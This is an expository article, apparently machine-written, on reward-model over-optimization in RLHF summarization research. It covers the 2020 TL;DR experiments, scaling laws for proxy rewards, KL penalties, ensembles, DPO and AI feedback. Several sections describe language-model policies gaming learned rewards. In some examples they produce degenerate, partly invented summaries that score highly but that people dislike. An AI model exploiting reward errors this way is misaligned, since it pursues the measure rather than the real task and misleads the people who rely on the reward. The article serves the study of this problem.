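This experiment used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, rather than one of the final two. It had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the final number. The researchers used PPO to train policies with different values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A smaller β lets a policy move further from the supervised baseline. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

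The reward model also predicts the results of these comparisons. The references score 0 on average, so a summary that scores 2 should beat a typical reference about 88% of the time.

With light optimization against the learned reward, labelers liked the summaries more. As optimization continued, their actual preference fell further below the predicted preference. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so policies with higher predicted scores tended to produce summaries that labelers liked less.

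Three policies trained on this reward model ended between 3.8 and 19.0 nats from the baseline, depending on β. The researchers also published summaries from a policy at 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, a distance of 250 nats means that each token is, on average, about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the baseline. At 14 nats, each token is about a third more probable. With a β of 0.05, the penalty at 250 nats would be 12.5 points of reward, so this policy must have been trained with a far weaker penalty or none.

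Stiennon and colleagues report this curve only for the earlier reward model. The final 1.3B policy, trained on the final reward model, ended 18.0 nats from the baseline, and labelers preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. That distance is therefore not harmful in itself, and how far a policy can safely move from the baseline depends on the reward model.

### Summaries at 250 nats

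In one of the eight published examples, a 28-year-old man in San Jose writes that he wants to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

All eight summaries follow almost the same template. It opens with someone behaving badly "despite" a good reason not to, followed by three question marks. This behavior is "negatively effecting" one or more areas of the writer's life. The rest contains "thoght" for "thought", the word "dumbass" and a plea for help that includes "pls". Six of the eight mention a compromise that someone has tried, but none of the reference summaries for those posts do, so the policy probably made up at least some of these compromises.

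The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The one about a broken fridge blames the landlord, and the one about old scars mentions people asking about them. A high reward apparently still depended on matching the post, but no longer on using normal English.

The template reads like an exaggerated summary of a relationship post, the most common kind in the dataset. The closing plea may exploit a bias toward summaries that end with "What should I do?" The final 1.3B reward model has this bias, and its predecessor probably did too.

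### How can quality fall while the reward rises?

The reward model was trained on a narrow range of summaries. About 9,000 of its 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy already optimized against an even earlier reward model, and none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its starting model. The rest paired a supervised baseline's summary with either a reference or another baseline summary. No labeler had compared a normal summary with one that ended in "pls halp", so the training data contained no direct evidence that such a summary is bad.

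A reward model will overrate some summaries and underrate others, and selecting the highest scores favors the overrated ones. Suppose that each score is the summary's true quality plus an error:

| Summary | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The errors average zero, so the reward model isn't biased overall. But C has the highest score mainly because of its large error. Choosing C instead of a random summary raises the score by 1.0 and the true quality by only 0.1.

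Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this effect. (Leo Gao of OpenAI is not the Yang Gao who worked on the 2019 reward.) If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as much as the score, but it never falls as the score rises. Random errors of this kind can therefore explain disappointing gains, but not the decline in quality that labelers saw in 2020.

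For quality to fall, the errors have to be especially large for some unusual kind of summary. Suppose that quality and error both have a variance of 1 for ordinary summaries, but that one summary in 10,000 is of an odd type with a true quality of −3 and a score of 7. With best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N summaries, the averages are:

| N | Chance of choosing the odd type | Average score | Average quality |
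|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 6.4 | −0.9 |

As a summarizer is optimized against a learned reward, its reward score keeps rising, but the quality of its summaries levels off and then collapses. Someone who inspected 100 summaries, each chosen by the reward from 10 candidates (N = 10), would probably find no odd ones.

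Lowering β can cause an equally sudden change. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the odd type would make up about 4% of the output when β is 1 and 69% when β is 0.5.

PPO can reach the odd type gradually. When a sampled summary scores unusually high, PPO makes similar summaries more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, some more extreme. A policy can reach a KL divergence of 250 nats this way, whereas best-of-N sampling would need about 10^109 samples per post to get that far, by the standard formula.

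Gao and colleagues think that errors outside the reward model's training range are the main reason quality eventually falls. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then keep adding words long after they stop being useful. In other OpenAI experiments, optimized policies had written very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

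### Reward is a better guide than distance

Labelers in 2020 judged PPO and best-of-N summaries about equally good at the same average reward, although PPO had moved much further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found, similarly, that true quality followed roughly the same path for both methods when plotted against the learned reward, but not when plotted against KL divergence. PPO did at first need a larger increase in the learned reward to achieve the same quality, but it reached a higher peak.

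PPO increases KL divergence more than best-of-N does because it can change the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. If the policy starts writing "boyfriend" instead of "bf", the divergence grows even if the reward model has no preference. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, whereas for best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N. Over-optimization therefore doesn't start at the same KL divergence for every method.

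### Training without a penalty in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues had already warned against letting a policy move too far from its starting model. In their example, the policy continued book passages rather than summarizing, and the reward was a classifier of Amazon reviews. They wrote that optimizing this reward without a constraint would produce incoherent text. Even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, policies that moved further earned more reward but wrote less natural continuations.

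This failure differs from the one in 2020. The classifier defined the task, so a high score was a success by definition. But the classifier measured only how positive a text was, and text can be very positive without making sense. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues considered the KL penalty part of the task definition. Labelers judged the style, and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

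The 2020 labelers judged the whole summary, including its clarity, and the reward learned from their judgments penalized incoherent text on its own when summaries resembled its training data. It did not do so for the strange summaries that optimization produced.

### Was this the first case?

Earlier work had also found that optimizing a learned reward can backfire. Stiennon and colleagues credit Cabi and colleagues (2019) with observing similar behavior in robotics. Peyrard and Gurevych saw it in extractive summarization in 2018, and Paulus and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2017 with ROUGE, which is not a learned reward.

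In a well-known example from the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. This case is slightly different because the people giving feedback were themselves mistaken, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the trick.

Work in 2020 was the first to measure this effect in a language model that writes its own text. Labelers judged summaries from policies optimized to many different degrees against a single reward model. By their judgments, quality peaked and then fell as optimization increased, but the reward model's scores did not reflect the decline.

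### Replacing labelers with a larger reward model

A curve like this takes many human judgments, because each point needs enough comparisons to measure small differences. To study many curves, Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the answer with the higher score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the policies' gold scores.

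They found that the gold score R follows simple formulas when d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization improves answers at the start, and β measures how strongly over-optimization worsens them.

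The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, or d² = 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Halving β would double the best achievable score and move the peak to 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, which is too many to draw in practice.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α / β − 1. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimization.

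Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at very small distances d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

These results come from training one reward model to imitate another. The gold and proxy models had the same basic design, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, while the 2020 labelers agreed with one another only about 72% of the time. Gao and colleagues list as limitations both the similarity between reward models and the gap between labels and what people want.

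### Do larger reward models and more labels prevent it?

Larger proxy reward models helped in these experiments. With the policy and the number of labels fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. Larger proxies therefore did little to speed up the early improvement, but they weakened the later decline and moved the peak to a higher KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

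More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different labels improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same labels four times during training didn't improve it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much more labels can achieve. According to their theory, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

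√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use.

The formula assumes that the quality of answers is normally distributed, so the best of n random answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect labels can only help find the best of those 2M. Limiting KL divergence to K nats has a similar effect, because it is roughly like choosing the best of exp(K) samples. The lower of the two limits determines the result, and optimizing beyond log M nats mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

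The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Going from 65,000 comparisons to a million would raise √(log M) by only about 12%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that each doubling of the data helps only a little.

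Taken literally, the theory puts the best KL divergence at about log M for M comparisons, or 11 nats for 65,000. The final policies of 2020 reached 14 and 18 nats. They weren't necessarily over-optimized, since some of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but trained no policies and used no human labels.

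### Do fresh labels prevent it?

The theory also assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance. Labels on the policy's latest summaries could be much more useful, because they can correct errors the policy has just begun to exploit. If a labeler compares a summary ending in "pls halp" with a normal one, the next reward model can learn to score the strange one lower.

Between their earlier reward model and the final ones, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 comparisons, of which about 12,100 included at least one summary from a PPO policy trained on the earlier reward model. They also kept improving their training settings and cleaning the data, so the effect of the new comparisons is unknown.

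The 2019 experiments compared fresh and old labels more directly. Labelers preferred the summarizers that received fresh labels during training, and Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the TL;DR model trained without them was often inaccurate. Fresh labels made no clear difference for the style tasks, where the model trained with them won 50% of comparisons for positive text and 52% for descriptive text. The researchers suggest that these tasks needed very little data.

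Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated labeling could help. Suppose researchers train a new reward model k times, and each one guides the policy over an equal share of the total distance d. If α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score increases by

β × d × log k

With an α of 1, a β of 0.4 and a distance of 5, which corresponds to 25 nats, the score with a single reward model is 1.78. Using four reward models in succession would add 0.4 × 5 × log 4 = 2.77, for a total of 4.55.

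This estimate is optimistic. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and it relies on the formula for reinforcement learning at short distances, where the formula is least reliable. It also leaves α unchanged, so random errors would still reduce each gain. Fresh labels are promising because they address the cause of the decline, but neither this calculation nor the 2019 and 2020 experiments measure how much of the decline they prevent.

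### Does the KL penalty prevent it?

A strong enough KL penalty keeps a policy from drifting as far as the one that produced the 250-nat summaries. In the 2020 experiment, raising β moved policies back from the range where labelers disliked their summaries. Aouad and colleagues describe limiting KL divergence as the consensus remedy for over-optimization.

But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. When they compared policies trained with different penalties, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. It also made the gold score level off sooner, at about the value an unpenalized policy had at the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs.

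The two positions are compatible. A penalty limits how far the policy goes, which is valuable when nobody knows where quality peaks, but in these experiments it didn't improve quality at a given distance. To choose β, researchers still need human judgments of policies at several distances, as in 2020. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the rising and falling curve as a standard problem and recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, because a high reward is not enough.

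### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If only one model overrates a strange summary, the other models' scores can offset the error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a related approach, which lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain so that the policy gains less from unreliable scores.

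These methods reduce over-optimization without eliminating it, as Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded about such ensembles. *PIRA* (2025) describes their benefit as "partial robustness" and many uncertainty-based methods as too complex to apply easily.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and the 2020 data suggest that shared errors are common. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline, the two final reward models from Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 78.8% of the time, but with a labeler only 65.8% and 70.8% of the time. Much of the disagreement with labelers comes from the labelers' own mistakes. But under a simple model that allows for those mistakes and treats all errors as independent, the two reward models should have agreed only about 68% of the time. Differences in difficulty between pairs could explain some of the excess,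 since both models get easy pairs right. However, the two models learned from the same comparisons, and both had a bias toward longer summaries that averaging them would not have removed.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Doing without a separate reward model, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), doesn't solve the problem either. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse:

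reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for each post

Any policy trained this way therefore implies a reward, which can be wrong about unusual text just as a separate reward model can.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO and similar methods. They had no gold reward, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's output to a human-written answer. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline could begin before DPO finished one pass through the comparisons.

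Length again played a part, but when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, the win rates changed while over-optimization remained and may even have become worse. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. These results depend on GPT-4's judgments, which may be biased, so they are weaker evidence than the human comparisons of 2020. But they show that the rise and fall can occur without PPO or a separate reward model, whenever training pushes a policy beyond what its comparisons can support.

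## What did later language-model training keep, and what did it replace?

In the eighteen months after the 2020 paper, OpenAI used the same procedure twice more, first to summarize whole books and then to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which produced the InstructGPT models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that their training "most closely" follows the 2020 paper. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 summarization papers.

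| | Reddit posts, 2020 | Books, 2021 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | Reddit users' summaries | labelers' summaries | labelers' answers |
| Human judgments | better of two | better of two | ranking of four to nine |
| Reward model's loss | pairwise | pairwise | pairwise |
| Training against the reward | PPO with KL penalty | reinforcement learning with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty |
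| Largest policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion |

Later training kept the same steps but used better examples for imitation. The 2020 models had imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote under their own posts, while both later projects paid labelers to write the examples.

### From posts to books

A labeler can't judge a summary of a novel without reading the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. They therefore split each book into passages, had a model summarize each one, and then had it summarize the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At every step, labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had just received.

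The 2020 policies had learned to write summaries close to the maximum allowed length, so labelers now judged how good a summary was for its length.

To test the system, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's. Many read like lists of events. Splitting the book also caused mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model couldn't see the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal.

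The book project also made a comparison that was missing in 2020, between having labelers write summaries and having them compare summaries. The same labelers did both tasks, and the researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models to summarize single passages. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained to imitate 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries.

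Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as written summaries, so the better model, trained on 10,000 of each, needed a third less labeling time than the one trained on 20,000 written summaries. This is good evidence for the choice of comparisons in 2020, although it concerns passages of fiction rather than Reddit posts. It also suggests that comparisons have an advantage only after the model has learned to summarize reasonably well by imitation.

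### From summaries to instructions

InstructGPT applied the procedure to almost any written request. Most of the prompts came from customers testing earlier versions of the models, and only 4.2% of the prompts used for the reward model asked for a summary. About 40 labelers wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage and ranked models' answers to about 33,000 others for the reward model.

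A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. They also changed the size of the reward model. In 2020, the reward model and the policy had always been the same size, but Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

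Another addition dealt with a problem that hardly mattered for a model that only summarized. Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French. The researchers therefore added a term to the objective:

penalized reward + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets how strongly training preserves what the model learned in pretraining. Preserving it greatly reduced the performance losses without making labelers like the answers less.

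In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

In 2020, the same workforce supplied the training data and judged the final summaries. Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. This rules out overfitting to particular people, but not to the kind of person the labeling companies hire, because the new labelers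 came from the same companies.

### Was the summarization work the template?

OpenAI's later language models clearly inherited their training procedure from the summarization work, partly because the same people worked on both. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three papers in the table. Researchers elsewhere also trace the procedure to summarization. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 Stanford paper by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, attributes the usual sequence of supervised training, reward learning and reinforcement learning to Ziegler and colleagues (2019). That gives the 2019 paper slightly too much credit, because its main models skipped the supervised stage.

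Most parts of the method predate the summarization work. The loop of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and using it to train a policy came from the 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, and the KL penalty came from work on melodies and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues trace their way of learning rewards to research on ranking search results, which used people's explicit judgments or their clicks. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they also list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation, story generation and several other language tasks.

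Böhm and colleagues appear in both lists too, but later work took little from their design, which reused ratings and kept BERT frozen. The OpenAI summarization papers showed that the older parts work together on a large pretrained language model, and added a way to manage labelers closely enough for their choices to be useful.

### A standard test set

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of TL;DR summaries, so other researchers could test new training methods without hiring labelers. In 2024, Huang and colleagues described TL;DR as one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF. They say researchers use it because summaries are short, so training takes little compute, and because a bad summary is easier to recognize than a bad answer to an open-ended request.

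The training comparisons cover 47 pairings of models or other summary sources, and the validation set covers 241, so a reward model has to score many kinds of summary that were absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter reward model was right 77% of the time on one batch of the validation data and 51% on another. A single accuracy figure for this dataset therefore depends a lot on the mix of batches.

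Most papers report how often a judge prefers a model's summary to the Reddit user's own, which is a low standard. In a later project, people preferred summaries by paid writers to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. A model that beats the Reddit summaries 70% of the time may therefore be no better than a competent person who takes some care.

### Reproducing the 2020 results

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure with open models and published more than 20 details that affected the outcome. One involves the marker placed at the end of a summary. Many programs also use this marker to fill unused space in a batch of texts. Training then ignores it, so the model never learns to end its summaries. The original paper doesn't discuss such details, which helps explain why outsiders had trouble repeating OpenAI's work.

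Larger models still performed better across four random seeds for each size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the references nearly 80% of the time. The PPO models also outperformed the supervised ones at every summary length.

The reproduction included an unplanned case of over-optimization. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from their starting model and had higher KL-penalized rewards than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, as OpenAI had in its main runs.

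The small reward model probably contributed. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of comparisons, worse than chance, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. The penalty was too weak to make up for such a poor reward.

Huang and colleagues also compared each word in their 1-billion-parameter models' summaries with what the pretrained model would have written next. Most words matched, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end. They suggest that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining.

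### Doing without the reward model

PPO needs several large models in memory and has to generate new summaries throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both by training the policy directly on the comparisons. The best policy under a KL penalty implies a reward for each summary, β log(π / ρ) + β log Z, where π and ρ are the probabilities that this policy and the starting model give the summary. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over all possible summaries of the post. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two summaries of the same post, so it cancels:

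P(A is better) = σ(β log(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β log(π(B) / ρ(B)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The right-hand side contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. The loss is the usual one, −log P(the preferred summary is better), except that training now adjusts the policy instead of a reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred summary 55 times as likely as it was (a log ratio of 4) and the rejected one about one-seventh as likely (a log ratio of −2). The implied rewards are now 0.4 and −0.2, the predicted probability is σ(0.6) = 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. As with an ordinary reward model, each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to the predicted probability that the rejected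 summary is the better one.

Log ratios of −2 and −8 would give the same loss as any other pair that differs by 6, even though both summaries have become less likely than at the start of training. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that the implied rewards of preferred and rejected summaries generally both fell during DPO training. The lost probability has to go to other text, and the comparisons don't measure how good that text is.

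Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the 2020 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO starting from the same supervised model. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 64%, so DPO was probably better in this experiment, but perhaps only slightly. On CNN/DM articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

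These results depend on how well the researchers ran PPO, which has many settings. Huang and colleagues later got nearly 80% from PPO, which suggests that 57% was not the best it could do, though they used a different judge and different starting models. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes, the rewards implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than the reward models did. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many words.

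DPO replaced PPO and the separate reward model, but kept the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula and the KL penalty. Its main advantage was that a laboratory with modest resources could use it.

### Models in place of labelers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google replaced the human labelers with PaLM 2, a family of language models. A large PaLM 2 model read a TL;DR post and two summaries of it, explained which summary was better, and then gave probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". Because such models tend to favor one position, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the 2020 human labels. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO.

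| Comparison, judged by people | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| human feedback against supervised baseline | 73% |
| AI feedback against supervised baseline | 71% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% |
| AI feedback from a labeler as small as the policy, against supervised baseline | 68% |
| direct AI scores against supervised baseline | 74% |

For the last result, the researchers dropped the reward model. During training, a small PaLM 2 model rated each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the average is 7.5 and the reward is about 0.44. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from the policy trained with a reward model and a labeler of the same small size.

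Lee and colleagues argue that direct scoring helps because a reward model becomes outdated as the policy's summaries change. That weakness led to the strange summaries of 2020. However, a model that rates summaries directly can also misjudge unusual text, and Lee and colleagues didn't optimize a policy far enough to show whether over-optimization sets in later.

The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but the experiment still relied on people. The researchers chose their prompts by how often the model's choices matched human labels from 2020. The prompt for summaries named coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, which labelers had also rated that year. People also judged the final summaries. The result shows that a model can apply a standard that people have already worked out and applied to thousands of examples of the same task.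 Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no further improvement.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats AI feedback as an established extension of RLHF that "can complement or replace human feedback" when human labels are scarce, expensive or inconsistent.

### Learning from written criticism

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, because people often disagreed about which of several flawed summaries was best. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried using such descriptions to train a model. InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a criticism of each summary. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers represented the meaning of the revisions and the criticism as vectors, and kept the revision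 whose vector was closest to the criticism's. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the revisions they had kept.

People preferred the new model's summaries to the Reddit references 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. For a model trained to imitate InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, the figure was 44%. With only 100 test posts, this difference could be due to chance, as could the new model's 57% win rate when the two were compared directly. The evidence that criticism improved the revisions is stronger. The chosen revision addressed at least one point in the criticism 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions made without seeing it.

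The method would probably not have worked with models as small as OpenAI's 2020 summarizers. In a simpler test, models were told to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time.

A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 posts and hired annotators. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, described the most important fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. People preferred these ideal summaries to the Reddit ones 72% of the time, so they were a much harder standard to meet.

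The earlier way of choosing revisions now beat a random choice only 48% of the time, perhaps because many annotators write criticism in more varied ways than a few researchers do. Asking a language model whether a revision had dealt with the criticism beat a random choice 56% of the time. Taking the longest revision did so 65% of the time, the most of any method, which suggests that these judges, too, preferred longer revisions.

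Combining both kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone. In the combined system, a model trained on the revisions wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked one. People preferred the selected summary to the annotators' own about 51% of the time. Written criticism is therefore a useful supplement to comparisons, but these experiments don't settle whether it also solves the original problem, because the researchers didn't measure whether annotators agree more about a summary's faults than about which summary is better.

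### What happened to ROUGE?

Researchers in this line of work stopped using ROUGE as their main measure of success but kept it for secondary purposes. Wu and colleagues reported ROUGE scores on BookSum, a set of book summaries whose creators had used ROUGE to compare systems. Their best model scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier abstractive system. Huang and colleagues used ROUGE to check that larger supervised models came closer to the reference summaries, which those models are trained to imitate.

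For the main comparisons, language models mostly replaced both ROUGE and people as judges. They are better judges than ROUGE, but their choices depend on the wording of the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important information better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. People chose DPO's 58% of the time, so relying on the simpler prompt would have given the wrong winner. The researchers needed human judgments to see that, with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the other prompt for their main results.

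Research from 2025 and 2026 kept some parts of the earlier method and replaced others. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the Reddit comparisons but used DPO and a model judge. The Skywork team still trained reward models on preferences, and two of the 2026 studies of length bias used GRPO instead of PPO. Chang and colleagues returned to word overlap as a reward, but with references written by strong language models.
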